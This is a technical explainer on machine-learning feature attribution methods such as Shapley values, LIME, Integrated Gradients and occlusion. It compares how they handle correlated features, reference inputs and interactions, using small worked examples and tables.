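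When x₂ is a copy of x₁, the models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ make the same predictions for every input that occurs in the data. Marginal replacement gives all the credit to x₁ for f and to x₂ for g, whereas conditional replacement gives both models the same scores. Frye and colleagues think that models that behave identically on real data should have identical explanations. Janzing and colleagues' reasoning implies that the explanations should differ because the models use different inputs.

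Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on what the user wants to know. They recommend marginal replacement for explaining why a bank's model refused a loan, but suggest that conditional replacement may be preferable when someone uses a model to learn about the world, for example to find the genes behind a drug response.

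For a linear model, the marginal score of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). Conditional replacement moves some of this credit between correlated features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues give the example of the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, evaluated at (1,1,1), with features that each have mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal scores are (1, 2, 3). If the features are normally distributed and only x₂ and x₃ are correlated, with correlation ρ, the conditional scores are (1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2). At ρ = 0.8 they are (1, 2.4, 2.6).

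Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested their view on both kinds of question. For a loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by score and set them to their average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal score. This result was bound to happen for a linear model, because the marginal score equals the change in the model's linear output when one feature moves to its average.

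The gene experiment, a fairer test, used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The researchers fitted a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. However, marginal scores did about as well when the researchers fitted a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

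Conditional scores can also be useful to an auditor. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without using body mass index, and conditional scores still gave the index credit because it was correlated with features the model used. Similar credit for a sensitive attribute could show that a model relies on stand-ins for it, though a simple correlation analysis might show the same thing.

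### Using causes in the world

The notation do(X_S = x_S) can also refer to changes in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

but they let a change in one feature affect the features it causes. In one of their examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature. The season affects the temperature, but the model uses only the temperature.

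Suppose that each degree adds 100 rentals and that the temperature averages 15 degrees over the year, 5 in winter and 16 in autumn. On a 13-degree day, the model predicts 200 fewer rentals than average whatever the season. The causal scores are half of what the season does to the expected number of rentals, and whatever remains of the gap:

| Day | Marginal: season, temperature | Causal: season, temperature |
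|---|---|---|
| Winter, 13 degrees | 0, −200 | −500, +300 |
| Autumn, 13 degrees | 0, −200 | +50, −250 |

Temperature gets a positive causal score in winter because 13 degrees is warm for that season. The marginal scores cannot show this because they include only a feature's direct effect on the output.

Causal scores also differ from conditional ones, because observing a feature tells us about its causes, whereas changing the feature does not affect them. In the copied-feature example, x₂ would score 0 if it were a copy of x₁, but 1/4 if x₁ were the copy. The user therefore has to know at least part of the causal structure, which the data alone may not reveal.

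### Avoiding unrealistic inputs altogether

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, agree that marginal scores depend too much on how the model behaves outside the data, but they find that conditional scores depend too much on the distribution of the data. Their method, ManifoldShap, still intervenes on features but runs the model only on realistic inputs.

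Li and Ting go further and reject every explanation that uses synthetic inputs. Their definition of feature attribution requires a method to build its explanation from an unmodified dataset. This rules out LIME and the usual sampling version of SHAP, which mixes values from different inputs. A Shapley method that retrains the model on each subset of features would qualify, but it is too slow to be practical.

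The DFAX method uses only the dataset and the model's predictions for it. A feature's score is the density of its value among examples with the same predicted class, minus its density among all other examples. For instance, if 60% of rejected applicants and 20% of accepted applicants have no savings, having no savings scores 0.4 for a rejected applicant.

DFAX measures how typical a feature's value is of a predicted class, which differs from what Janzing and colleagues set out to measure. It would give an exact copy of a feature the same score as the original even if the model didn't use the copy. It also considers one feature at a time. Suppose a model returns 1 when two binary features differ and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations of their values are equally common. Each value is then equally common in both classes, so both features score zero, although together they determine the output.

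Li and Ting acknowledge that LIME and sampled Shapley values have "a different objective", which is to describe the model's behaviour over all possible inputs. They consider this less useful in practice than describing its behaviour on the kind of data it was built for. But a programmer testing how the model handles unusual inputs would need to run it on such inputs.

### Unrealistic inputs in LIME and Integrated Gradients

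LIME's sampling creates the same kinds of mixtures as marginal replacement. In tabular data, a sample may combine the lowest quartile of age with the highest quartile of work experience. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example of how altered images could distort Shapley scores. If a classifier tends to label any image with many random black pixels as a dog, the scores for a photograph of a dog will partly reflect how the classifier responds to black pixels. The flat patches of colour in LIME's altered images could distort its explanations in the same way.

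Integrated Gradients does not mix features from different inputs, but the points on its path from the reference to the input can still be unrealistic. If the reference is a black image and the input is a photograph, these points are unnaturally dark versions of the photograph. In genetic data, where a feature may be the number of copies of a gene variant a person has, the path passes through fractions of a copy. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that rounding each feature to a valid number still leaves combinations that nobody in the data has. It proposes a path through the genotypes of actual people instead.

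Changing the path between the same endpoints can change how credit for an interaction is divided among features. In the running example with reference (0,1,0), the straight path gives attributions of (2, 0, 1). A path that first goes to (0,0,0) and then straight to (1,1,1) gives (2, 2/3, 1/3). The second path gives x₂ credit even though x₂ starts and ends at the same value, so the choice of path can undo the effect of changing the reference.

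Kavak and Wachinger tested whether more realistic paths improve explanations of image classifiers. Other researchers had used generative models to create curved paths through more natural-looking images. When Kavak and Wachinger replaced those paths with straight lines between the same endpoints, the scores did as well or better on their tests. Their best method averaged the scores from straight lines that began at several images of random noise. It ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. An image of random noise is no more realistic than a black one, so the result does not support the idea that explanations are good because the inputs are realistic. However, some of the tests delete pixels, so they also rely on unrealistic images.

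Someone can deliberately make explanations that rely on unrealistic inputs misleading, because they can change how a model responds to those inputs while barely changing its predictions for real ones.

### Choosing a reference for tables, images and text

For tabular data, common references are zeros, the average of the training data and a sample of background inputs. Zero may be meaningless, as with an applicant aged 0, but it equals the average if the software has standardised the features. An average can also match no real applicant. If 30% of applicants own a home, the reference applicant owns 0.3 of one. A background sample avoids both problems and lets the user choose a relevant group. A rejected applicant might learn more from being compared with accepted applicants than with all applicants.

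*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews some less common choices, including an input on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided between two classes, and an input as far as possible from the one being explained. One study it reviews compared the most distant input with zeros, noise and blurred images, and found that none of them was best for its task.

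A black reference image gives black pixels no credit, as with the handwritten digits, even if they belong to a black cat that the model has recognised. A uniform grey reference has the same problem with pixels of that grey. A blurred copy of the photograph removes fine detail but keeps broad areas of colour, so the scores mostly reflect the detail. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) treats each of these choices as an assumption about what it means for part of an image to be missing.

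Specialised images may need a different comparison. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a model that detects tumours in microscope slides. The model's inputs are lists of numbers, each representing a small patch of tissue. A list of zeros may have an unintended meaning for such a model, and the average patch tends to resemble the most common class. The method therefore compares a slide that has a tumour with patches from slides that don't. Its scores show what separates the two classes and give little credit to features common to both.

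For text, the reference may be an empty string or zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. LIME instead deletes words, which can leave ungrammatical sentences. Deleting words from a language model's prompt can cause the same problem. A model's output for an empty text may not be neutral. If a sentiment classifier returns 0.6 for an empty review and 0.9 for the review being explained, a complete method divides only the 0.3 difference among the words.

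## When do the methods agree, and why do they differ?

The methods give these scores for the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂²x₃ with input (1,1,1) and reference (0,0,0):

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gradient×Input | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
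| LIME, very wide kernel | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 |

The methods all agree on x₁, whose effect doesn't depend on the other features, but disagree on x₂ and x₃, which affect the output only together. Such disagreements also occur with trained models, but in a formula this small we can trace each one to its cause.

### Linear models and slightly beyond

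For a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, most of the differences disappear. Replacing xᵢ with its reference value rᵢ changes the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

which is the occlusion score. The change is the same whichever other features are present, so averaging it over all orders of arrival gives the same Shapley value. The slope is wᵢ everywhere on the path from the reference to the input, so Integrated Gradients also gives wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). Gradient×Input gives wᵢxᵢ, which is the same number if the reference is zero.

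With any other reference, Gradient×Input agrees with the other three methods only if the user multiplies each slope by the input's distance from the reference. Suppose the investor who put $100,000 into an investment that returns 1.05 times the money, and $1,000 into one that returns 10 times, is compared with an average investor who put in $80,000 and $2,000. The other three methods give $21,000 and −$10,000, which sum to the $11,000 difference between the two investors' final capitals. Without the correction, Gradient×Input still gives $105,000 and $10,000.

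LIME matches the other methods only with the right settings. If its masks use the same reference, the model's output is exactly linear in the masks, so the regression recovers wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) with any kernel. The user must switch off the penalty, which would shrink the coefficients. If LIME fits feature values instead of masks, each coefficient is a slope. The user must convert it back to the feature's original units if LIME standardized the feature, then multiply it by xᵢ − rᵢ. The user must also turn off the default quartile bins, because a binned coefficient can be zero when the slope is not.

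Shapley values with marginal replacement also fit this pattern, with the background average as the reference. Shapley values with conditional replacement do not, because conditioning moves credit between correlated features even in a linear model.

Several of the methods also agree on some nonlinear models. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), then occlusion, Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LIME with masks all give feature i a score of gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(rᵢ). Gradient×Input can give a different score. For f(x) = x₁² + x₂ at (3, 1) with r₁ = 0, it gives x₁ a score of 3 × 6 = 18, while the others give 9. Gradient×Input can therefore differ from the other methods when the model is nonlinear in a single feature, but the others differ from each other only if features interact.

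A user can test a model for interactions by comparing its Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for the same reference. If they differ by more than numerical error, the model must contain an interaction. But the two methods can also agree when a model contains interactions. Sarpong and Commey give the example of x₁x₂ at (1,1), which consists only of an interaction, and both methods give (1/2, 1/2).

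### How methods remove features and summarise the effects

Covert and colleagues attribute the differences among removal-based methods to how each method removes features, which output it measures, and how it summarises the results.

| Method | Removal | Output | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | remove one feature |
| PredDiff | conditional replacement | prediction | remove one feature |
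| LIME for images | default values | prediction | fit an additive model |
| KernelSHAP | marginal replacement | prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | conditional replacement | error over a dataset | Shapley value |

The choices are independent, so researchers can combine them freely. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way.

The choice of output can reverse a score's sign. Suppose the correct answer for the running example is 2. Removing x₂ lowers the prediction from 3 to 2 and the squared error from 1 to 0. Occlusion gives x₂ a score of 1 if it measures the prediction, but −1 if it measures how much the feature reduces the error.

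How a method summarizes the model's outputs matters just as much. Occlusion removes each feature from the full input and gives (2,1,1). Adding each feature alone to the empty input gives (2,0,0), because x₂ and x₃ each affect the output only when the other is present. The RISE method scores a feature by the average output over the coalitions that include it, which gives (2.25, 1.5, 1.5) if all coalitions are equally likely. It does not subtract the average output over the coalitions without the feature, so even a feature that the model ignores would score 1.25.

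Covert and colleagues point out that scoring a feature by adding it alone, by removing it alone or by its Shapley value satisfies symmetry and additivity and gives zero to unused features. The Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions with equal weight, also has these properties. LIME computes the Banzhaf value when it uses equal weights and no penalty. Of the four scores, only the Shapley value is complete, so the case for choosing it over the others depends on whether the user needs scores that add up.

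Gevaert and Saeys (2024) extend this account in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. They split a model into a constant, a piece for each feature and a piece for each group of features, and prove that every valid split corresponds to some way of removing features. Any removal-based score is therefore a game-theoretic value for some game, even if its inventors did not use game theory.

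One consequence is that the formula alone does not determine which features interact. With reference (0,1,0), the term splits as

x₂²x₃ = x₃ + (x₂² − 1)x₃

The second piece is zero at x₂ = 1, so x₃ has a separate effect of 1 and no interaction remains at the input. This is why occlusion, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all gave (2,0,1) with that reference.

### Where each method fits its linear model

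The removal account leaves out gradient methods. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, include them by treating eight methods as ways of fitting a linear model g to f. Each method minimises a loss averaged over a neighbourhood of the input. The loss is either the squared error between the outputs of f and g or the squared difference between their gradients, ‖∇f − ∇g‖², which Han and colleagues call gradient matching.

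| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | normal noise, shrinking to zero | gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | normal noise | gradient matching |
| C-LIME | normal noise | squared error |
| Integrated Gradients | the line from zero to the input | gradient matching |
| Gradient×Input | the end of that line nearest the input | gradient matching |
| Occlusion | one feature masked at a time | squared error |
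| LIME | random masks, exponential kernel | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | random masks, Shapley weights | squared error |

Gradient matching produces average slopes because a linear model has one fixed slope per feature, and the number with the smallest total squared distance to a set of numbers is their average. Averaging the slopes over noisy copies of the input gives the SmoothGrad score. Averaging them along the line from zero to the input gives the slope used in Integrated Gradients, which still has to be multiplied by the feature's value.

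The scores depend heavily on the neighbourhood a method uses. C-LIME, a variant of LIME that adds normal noise to the feature values, uses only the model's outputs, whereas SmoothGrad uses gradients. But both use the same neighbourhood, and with enough samples they give the same scores, (2, 2, 1 + σ²) in the running example. LIME and KernelSHAP can disagree even though they use the same loss.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best possible simple model. For example, the interaction calculation from the first section gives 1 for the term x₂²x₃ but 0 for any linear formula. The absolute values of the formula's errors at the four points in that calculation must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or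 more.

The methods place this unavoidable error differently:

| Method | Both present | One present | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very wide kernel | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A user who knows which altered inputs matter can choose a method based on them. For LIME, Han and colleagues also recommend holding back some of the altered inputs to test the surrogate, since it can overfit a small sample.

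The framework's rule is to choose a method that recovers the model exactly if the model is of the same simple kind as the explanation. For the investor, the weights 1.05 and 10 give the final capital for any pair of investments, while the contributions $105,000 and $10,000 give it only when each actual investment is either included in full or left out. This is a good reason to prefer slopes when features vary continuously. But the rule doesn't determine how to divide an interaction, because it tests methods only on models that a linear explanation can reproduce. The framework also doesn't cover DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation.

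### How methods divide an interaction

Deng and colleagues derive their independent and interaction effects from a Taylor expansion of the output around the reference. Each term in the expansion contains a product of powers of the features' distances from the reference. They prove that each of fourteen methods computes a weighted sum of these effects, using its own weights.

Consider a term worth I that involves k features, in which feature i has the exponent κᵢ. The table gives feature i's share, and then the shares for the running example's interaction and for an example from Deng and colleagues, both with every feature at 1:

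| Method | Share | x₂²x₃ | x₁²x₂x₃² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | I | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Shapley values | I/k | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | I/2^(k−1) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Integrated Gradients | I·κᵢ/(sum of exponents) | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 |
| Gradient×Input | I·κᵢ | 2, 1 | 2, 1, 2 |

LIME is not one of the fourteen methods, but the share it gives a feature follows from the probability that all the other features in the term are present. Deng and colleagues analyse Gradient×Input by expanding around the input instead of the reference. Here, the Gradient×Input share comes from differentiating the term directly, which brings down the exponent 2 from x₂².

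Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients rank x₂ and x₃ in the same order because both methods use the exponents, but only Integrated Gradients divides by the sum of the exponents. LIME and the Shapley value agree on an interaction between two features but differ on an interaction among three.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should cover nearly all the terms, give each term only to the features in it, and divide it completely. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet all three conditions. Occlusion fails to meet them all because it counts interactions more than once, and Gradient×Input because it uses only first-order terms. The conditions don't determine whether x₂ should get 1/2 or 2/3.

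Deng and colleagues suggest that the better method depends on the task. They think Shapley values may suit images better, because Integrated Gradients tends to give bright pixels a larger share of an interaction. The model x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂² shows how this can happen. It is symmetric in its two features, and at (2,1) its terms equal 4 and 2. The Shapley value gives each feature 3. Integrated Gradients gives the larger feature 2/3 of 4 plus 1/3 of 2, or 10/3, and the smaller one 8/3. This difference is a bias only if brightness should not affect how an interaction is divided.

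They checked their formulas on a small network trained on handwritten digits. Using only first- and second-order terms, the formulas came within 3% of the actual scores for all seven methods tested. This was an easy test, because they made each reference by adding random noise to the input, and an expansion with so few terms is most accurate over short distances. A Taylor expansion also requires a smooth function, so for networks built from max(0, z) the theory applies only to a smoothed version.

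### One regression with different weights

LIME and KernelSHAP minimise the same sum of weighted squared errors if LIME uses the same replacement values and no penalty. Only the weights differ. For ten features, and with the number of absent features as LIME's squared distance, the weight falls on coalitions of different sizes as follows:

| Features present | KernelSHAP | LIME, very wide kernel | LIME, σ = 1 |
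|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact fit | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 19.6% | 1.0% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 24.6% | 7.4% |
| 9 | 19.6% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| 10 | exact fit | 0.1% | 4.4% |

The KernelSHAP percentages are shares of the weight on coalitions of one to nine features. KernelSHAP weights nearly empty and nearly full inputs equally. A very wide LIME kernel puts most of its weight on inputs with about half their features present, because there are more of them, while a narrower kernel favours nearly full inputs. At the extreme, if only the full input and the inputs missing one feature get any weight, the regression becomes equivalent to occlusion.

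No single kernel width makes LIME return Shapley values for a model with both two-feature and three-feature interactions. With this kernel, LIME in effect keeps each feature with probability q, which depends on the width. Each feature in a k-feature interaction then receives q^(k−1) of the interaction's worth, while its Shapley share is 1/k. The two shares are equal at q = 1/2 for two features and at q ≈ 0.58 for three.

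Averaging over every q does work, because

∫₀¹ q^(k−1) dq = 1/k

A Shapley value is therefore the average of LIME's scores over neighbourhoods that range from almost empty inputs to almost full ones. LIME's kernel covers only the upper half of that range, from q = 1/2 to q = 1. The calculation uses Owen's extension of coalitional games to a continuous scale, which Sarpong and Commey mention as a tool for analysing interactions.

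### A case where Integrated Gradients and Shapley values disagree completely

A workshop with x₁ bicycle frames and x₂ pairs of wheels can build min(x₁, x₂) bicycles, so with one frame and three pairs of wheels it can build one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* compares the two methods on this function, with input (1,3) and reference (0,0).

Integrated Gradients follows the path (α, 3α). The number of frames is always the smaller one, so the slope is 1 for frames and 0 for wheels, and the scores are (1,0). Neither part produces a bicycle alone, so whichever is added second adds one bicycle, and the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2).

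Both calculations can be described as a gradual increase from nothing to the full stock. Integrated Gradients increases the amounts, so at 10% of the way there are 0.1 frames and 0.3 pairs of wheels, and wheels are not scarce at any point. The Shapley value increases the probability that each stock is there in full. At 10%, each stock is present one time in ten. A bicycle needs both frames and wheels, and in this calculation the wheels are often missing.

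Both results satisfy their methods' symmetry conditions. The function treats its two inputs alike, but Integrated Gradients has to give them equal scores only if their values are also equal, and here they are 1 and 3. The Shapley value has to give them equal scores because they make the same marginal contributions.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The choice is less arbitrary once the user knows how the inputs might change. Losing half the wheels would not reduce production, while losing half the frames would halve it, so (1,0) suits a manager who expects partial shortages. The score of 0 for wheels does not mean that the factory could do without them. If a supplier delivers either everything or nothing, both deliveries are essential, and (1/2, 1/2) is the better description.

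Integrated Gradients also has a practical weakness here, because a small change in the input can move all the credit from one feature to the other. At (1, 1.01) it gives all the credit to frames, and at (1.01, 1) it gives all of it to wheels, while the Shapley value gives half to each in both cases. The jump occurs because min(x₁, x₂) has a kink where x₁ = x₂. Integrated Gradients is continuous in the input only for sufficiently smooth models, although Sarpong and Commey list it as continuous.

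### Properties and costs

In this table, a method is symmetric if it meets the symmetry-preservation condition from the section on gradient methods, and d is the number of features.

| Method | Complete | Symmetric | Access needed | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no | yes | gradients | 1 backward pass |
| Gradient×Input | for some models | yes | gradients | 1 backward pass |
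| SmoothGrad | no | yes, apart from random error | gradients | 1 backward pass per noisy copy |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | gradients | usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| DeepLIFT | yes | depends on the network | all layers | 1 backward pass |
| Occlusion | no | yes | outputs | d + 1 runs |
| LIME with masks | not in general | yes, if it keeps all features, apart from random error | outputs | 1 run per sample, often thousands |
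| Exact Shapley values | yes | yes | outputs | 2^d runs per reference |
| KernelSHAP | yes | yes, apart from random error | outputs | 1 run per sampled coalition and background input |
| TreeSHAP | yes | yes | the trees | grows with trees × leaves × depth² |

Several entries differ from Sarpong and Commey's survey. Gradient×Input is complete for some nonlinear models, although they write that it is complete only for linear ones. For the bicycle workshop it gives (1,0), which sums to the correct output of 1. It also sums to the correct output for any network that uses only max(0, z) and has no constant terms. Doubling all the inputs of such a network doubles its output, so its slopes stay the same along the line from zero, and Gradient×Input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero reference.

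Their table does not mark the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, SmoothGrad or LIME as symmetric, although all four meet their definition, apart from random error and LIME's selection of features. Swapping two interchangeable features with equal values leaves the model and the input unchanged, so the features must have equal slopes and equal coefficients in LIME's regression. The table does mark DeepLIFT as symmetric, but DeepLIFT can give such features different scores. Suppose a model adds the outputs of the two equivalent networks from the section on gradient methods, for which the Rescale rule gave the first input 1.5 and 2. If x₁ is the first input of one network, x₂ is the first input of the other, and the networks share their second input, the model treats x₁ and x₂ alike. At x₁ = x₂ = 3, with the shared input at 1, DeepLIFT still scores them 1.5 and 2.

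The amount of computation often determines which method to use for large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one. Occlusion then takes 10,001 runs of the model, as does a single random order in a Shapley estimate, while Integrated Gradients usually takes at most 300 backward passes. Grouping the pixels into 50 superpixels reduces occlusion to 51 runs, but exact Shapley values would still take about 10¹⁵ runs.

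## Which features can these scores not tell apart?

Features that act in quite different ways can get identical scores. Consider three functions of two features, each with input (1,1) and reference (0,0):

AND: f(x) = x₁x₂

OR: f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Average: f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2

AND, OR and the average of two features all rise from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. AND outputs 0 unless both features are present, while OR outputs 1 if either is present. In the average, each feature adds 1/2 whether or not the other is present.

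| Method | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| LIME, very wide kernel | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Suppose x₁ = 1 means that a loan applicant has a steady income, x₂ = 1 means that they own a home, and an output of 1 means approval. For an applicant with both, the Shapley values are the same whether the model computes AND or OR. But if the applicant lost either one, the AND model would reject them and the OR model would still approve them.

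Occlusion and the gradient separate the three functions, but they give both of OR's features a score of zero, the same score they give a feature that the model never uses. If we add an unused feature x₃ to OR, occlusion gives (0, 0, 0), whereas the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2, 0). Occlusion and the gradient also give AND the same scores as the plain sum x₁ + x₂, although in the sum neither feature's effect depends on the other feature. The occlusion scores total 2 for both functions, but the output rises by 1 for AND and by 2 for the sum. In a model with many features, a mismatch between the total and the change in output reveals an interaction but doesn't show which features take part.

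If LIME's kernel in effect keeps each feature with probability q, each feature scores q in AND, 1 − q in OR and 1/2 in the average. At a kernel width of 1, these scores are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.50, so a narrower kernel can distinguish functions that a very wide one cannot. With the very wide kernel, the three surrogates differ only in their intercepts, which are −1/4 for AND, 1/4 for OR and 0 for the average.

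### Necessity and sufficiency

Logic describes the difference between AND and OR with the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot occur without it, as air is necessary for human life. A condition is sufficient if it guarantees the result, as being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine.

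With a reference input, we can measure both by degree. A feature's necessity is its occlusion score. Its sufficiency is the effect of adding it alone to the reference:

sufficiency of feature i = f(r with rᵢ replaced by xᵢ) − f(r)

| Function | Necessity of each feature | Sufficiency of each feature | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

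When there are only two features, a feature's Shapley value is the average of its necessity and its sufficiency. A score of 1/2 can therefore mean that the feature is fully necessary but not at all sufficient, fully sufficient but not at all necessary, or half necessary and half sufficient.

Features can also act differently within one function and still tie. Take

f(x) = x₁/2 + x₂x₃

with input (1,1,1) and reference (0,0,0). The output is 1.5, and the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), as are the Integrated Gradients scores. But x₁ acts alone, while x₂ and x₃ do nothing without each other. Someone who added up the scores would expect the output to fall by 1 if any two features were removed. That is right for x₂ and x₃, but removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by the full 1.5.

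### Ties that symmetry requires and ties that lose information

The symmetry condition requires some ties. In AND, swapping x₁ and x₂ changes neither the function nor the input, so there is no reason to give one feature more credit. The same is true of the two features in OR, and of x₂ and x₃ in the last example.

No complete and symmetric method can distinguish AND, OR and the average of two features. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to the function's rise of 1, and symmetry requires interchangeable features to score the same, so each gets 1/2 whatever the function does when only one is present. Symmetry alone doesn't require a feature of AND to score the same as a feature of OR, because it only compares features within one function. Switching from Shapley values to Integrated Gradients doesn't help, since both are complete and symmetric. Occlusion can distinguish the three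 functions because it isn't complete.

The tie between x₁ and x₂ in x₁/2 + x₂x₃ has a different cause. Symmetry does not require equal scores here, because x₁ alone produces 1/2 and x₂ alone produces nothing. But x₁ adds 1/2 in every order of arrival, while x₂ adds 1 when it arrives after x₃ and 0 when it arrives before, so their average contributions happen to be equal. If the coefficient of x₁ were 0.6, the scores would differ, although x₁ would still act alone and x₂ would still depend on x₃.

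A method that reports one number per feature has to discard most of what the value function contains. With ten features, the value function has 1,023 outputs besides the reference, one for each combination of features, and the method reduces them to 10 scores. Information is lost even with two features. If each feature alone produces t and both together produce 1, the Shapley values are 1/2 each for every t, so they can't distinguish AND (t = 0), the average (t = 1/2) and OR (t = 1).

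### Features that both score zero

A feature that the model uses can also get the same zero score as one it ignores. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that returns 1 if x₁ − x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise, and ignores a third feature, x₃. With input (1,1,1) and reference (0,0,0), no mixture of the two makes x₁ − x₂ exceed 1, so the output is 0 for all eight coalitions. Every method that compares these outputs gives all three features a score of zero.

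Another reference can separate them. With (0,−1,0) as the reference, the model returns 1 when x₁ is present and x₂ is absent, and the Shapley values become (1/2, −1/2, 0). A background sample that includes such inputs would also help, but a user can't know in advance whether the sample contains them.

Chen, Cai and colleagues propose FANS, a method that searches more widely. To score x₁, it considers inputs with nearly the same x₁ whose other features may differ, such as (1, −0.5, 1), for which the model returns 1. Resetting x₁ to 0 changes the output to 0, whereas resetting x₃ never changes it. FANS estimates the probability that altering a feature is both necessary and sufficient for a change in the prediction. It first collects inputs according to whether one alteration changed their predictions, then makes a different alteration to the same inputs and counts how many predictions change.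 The score is the highest such probability that a heuristic search finds over different neighbourhoods and thresholds for what counts as a change.

The researchers report that FANS outperformed existing methods on six image and graph benchmarks. But its score measures something broader than an attribution score does. In the example, x₁ gets credit because it matters for other inputs, not because it made a difference between this input and the reference.

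### Six ways for a feature to act

A score could come with a label for how the feature acts. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, assigns one of six labels by running the model on four inputs. Two are the input being explained and an input drawn from the background data. The other two are hybrids: the explained input with feature i taken from the background input, and the background input with feature i taken from the explained one. Differences between the four outputs give three effects:

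- The standalone effect is the change when feature i joins the background input.
- The in-context effect is the change when feature i joins the other features of the explained input.
- The remaining effect is the change that those other features produce without feature i.

Oh averages each effect over many background inputs. The standalone and in-context effects are averaged versions of sufficiency and necessity as defined above, and the in-context effect minus the standalone effect measures the interaction between the feature and all the others. The first label in this table whose rule fits applies:

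| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | neither effect is large enough to matter | an unused feature |
| Standalone | the effects are about the same | x₁ in the average |
| Reversed | the effects have opposite signs | x₁ in 2x₁ − 3x₁x₂ when x₂ is near 1 |
| Amplified | the in-context effect is larger | x₁ in AND at (1,1) |
| Redundant | the in-context effect is smaller, and the other features supply at least half of the difference | x₁ in OR at (1,1) |
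| Gated | the in-context effect is smaller, and the other features do not make up for it | x₁ in AND at (1,0) |

In x₁/2 + x₂x₃, the three tied features get different labels: x₁ is standalone, and x₂ and x₃ are amplified.

Redundant and gated features are the hardest to distinguish. Oh compares an OR in which both features are high with an AND in which x₁ is high and x₂ is low, where "high" means above 0.5 and each feature is high in half of the background data. The average outputs are:

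| Features present | OR, both high | AND, x₁ high and x₂ low |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 |

The interaction between the two features is −0.25 for OR, as in the "1 OR 1" example from the Shapley section, and 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 for AND. The Shapley value of x₁ is 1/8 in both cases. Yet once x₂ is known, x₁ has no further effect in OR because x₂ already makes the output 1, and none in AND because x₂ makes it 0. Without x₁, x₂ raises the average output by 0.25 in OR and lowers it by 0.25 in AND.

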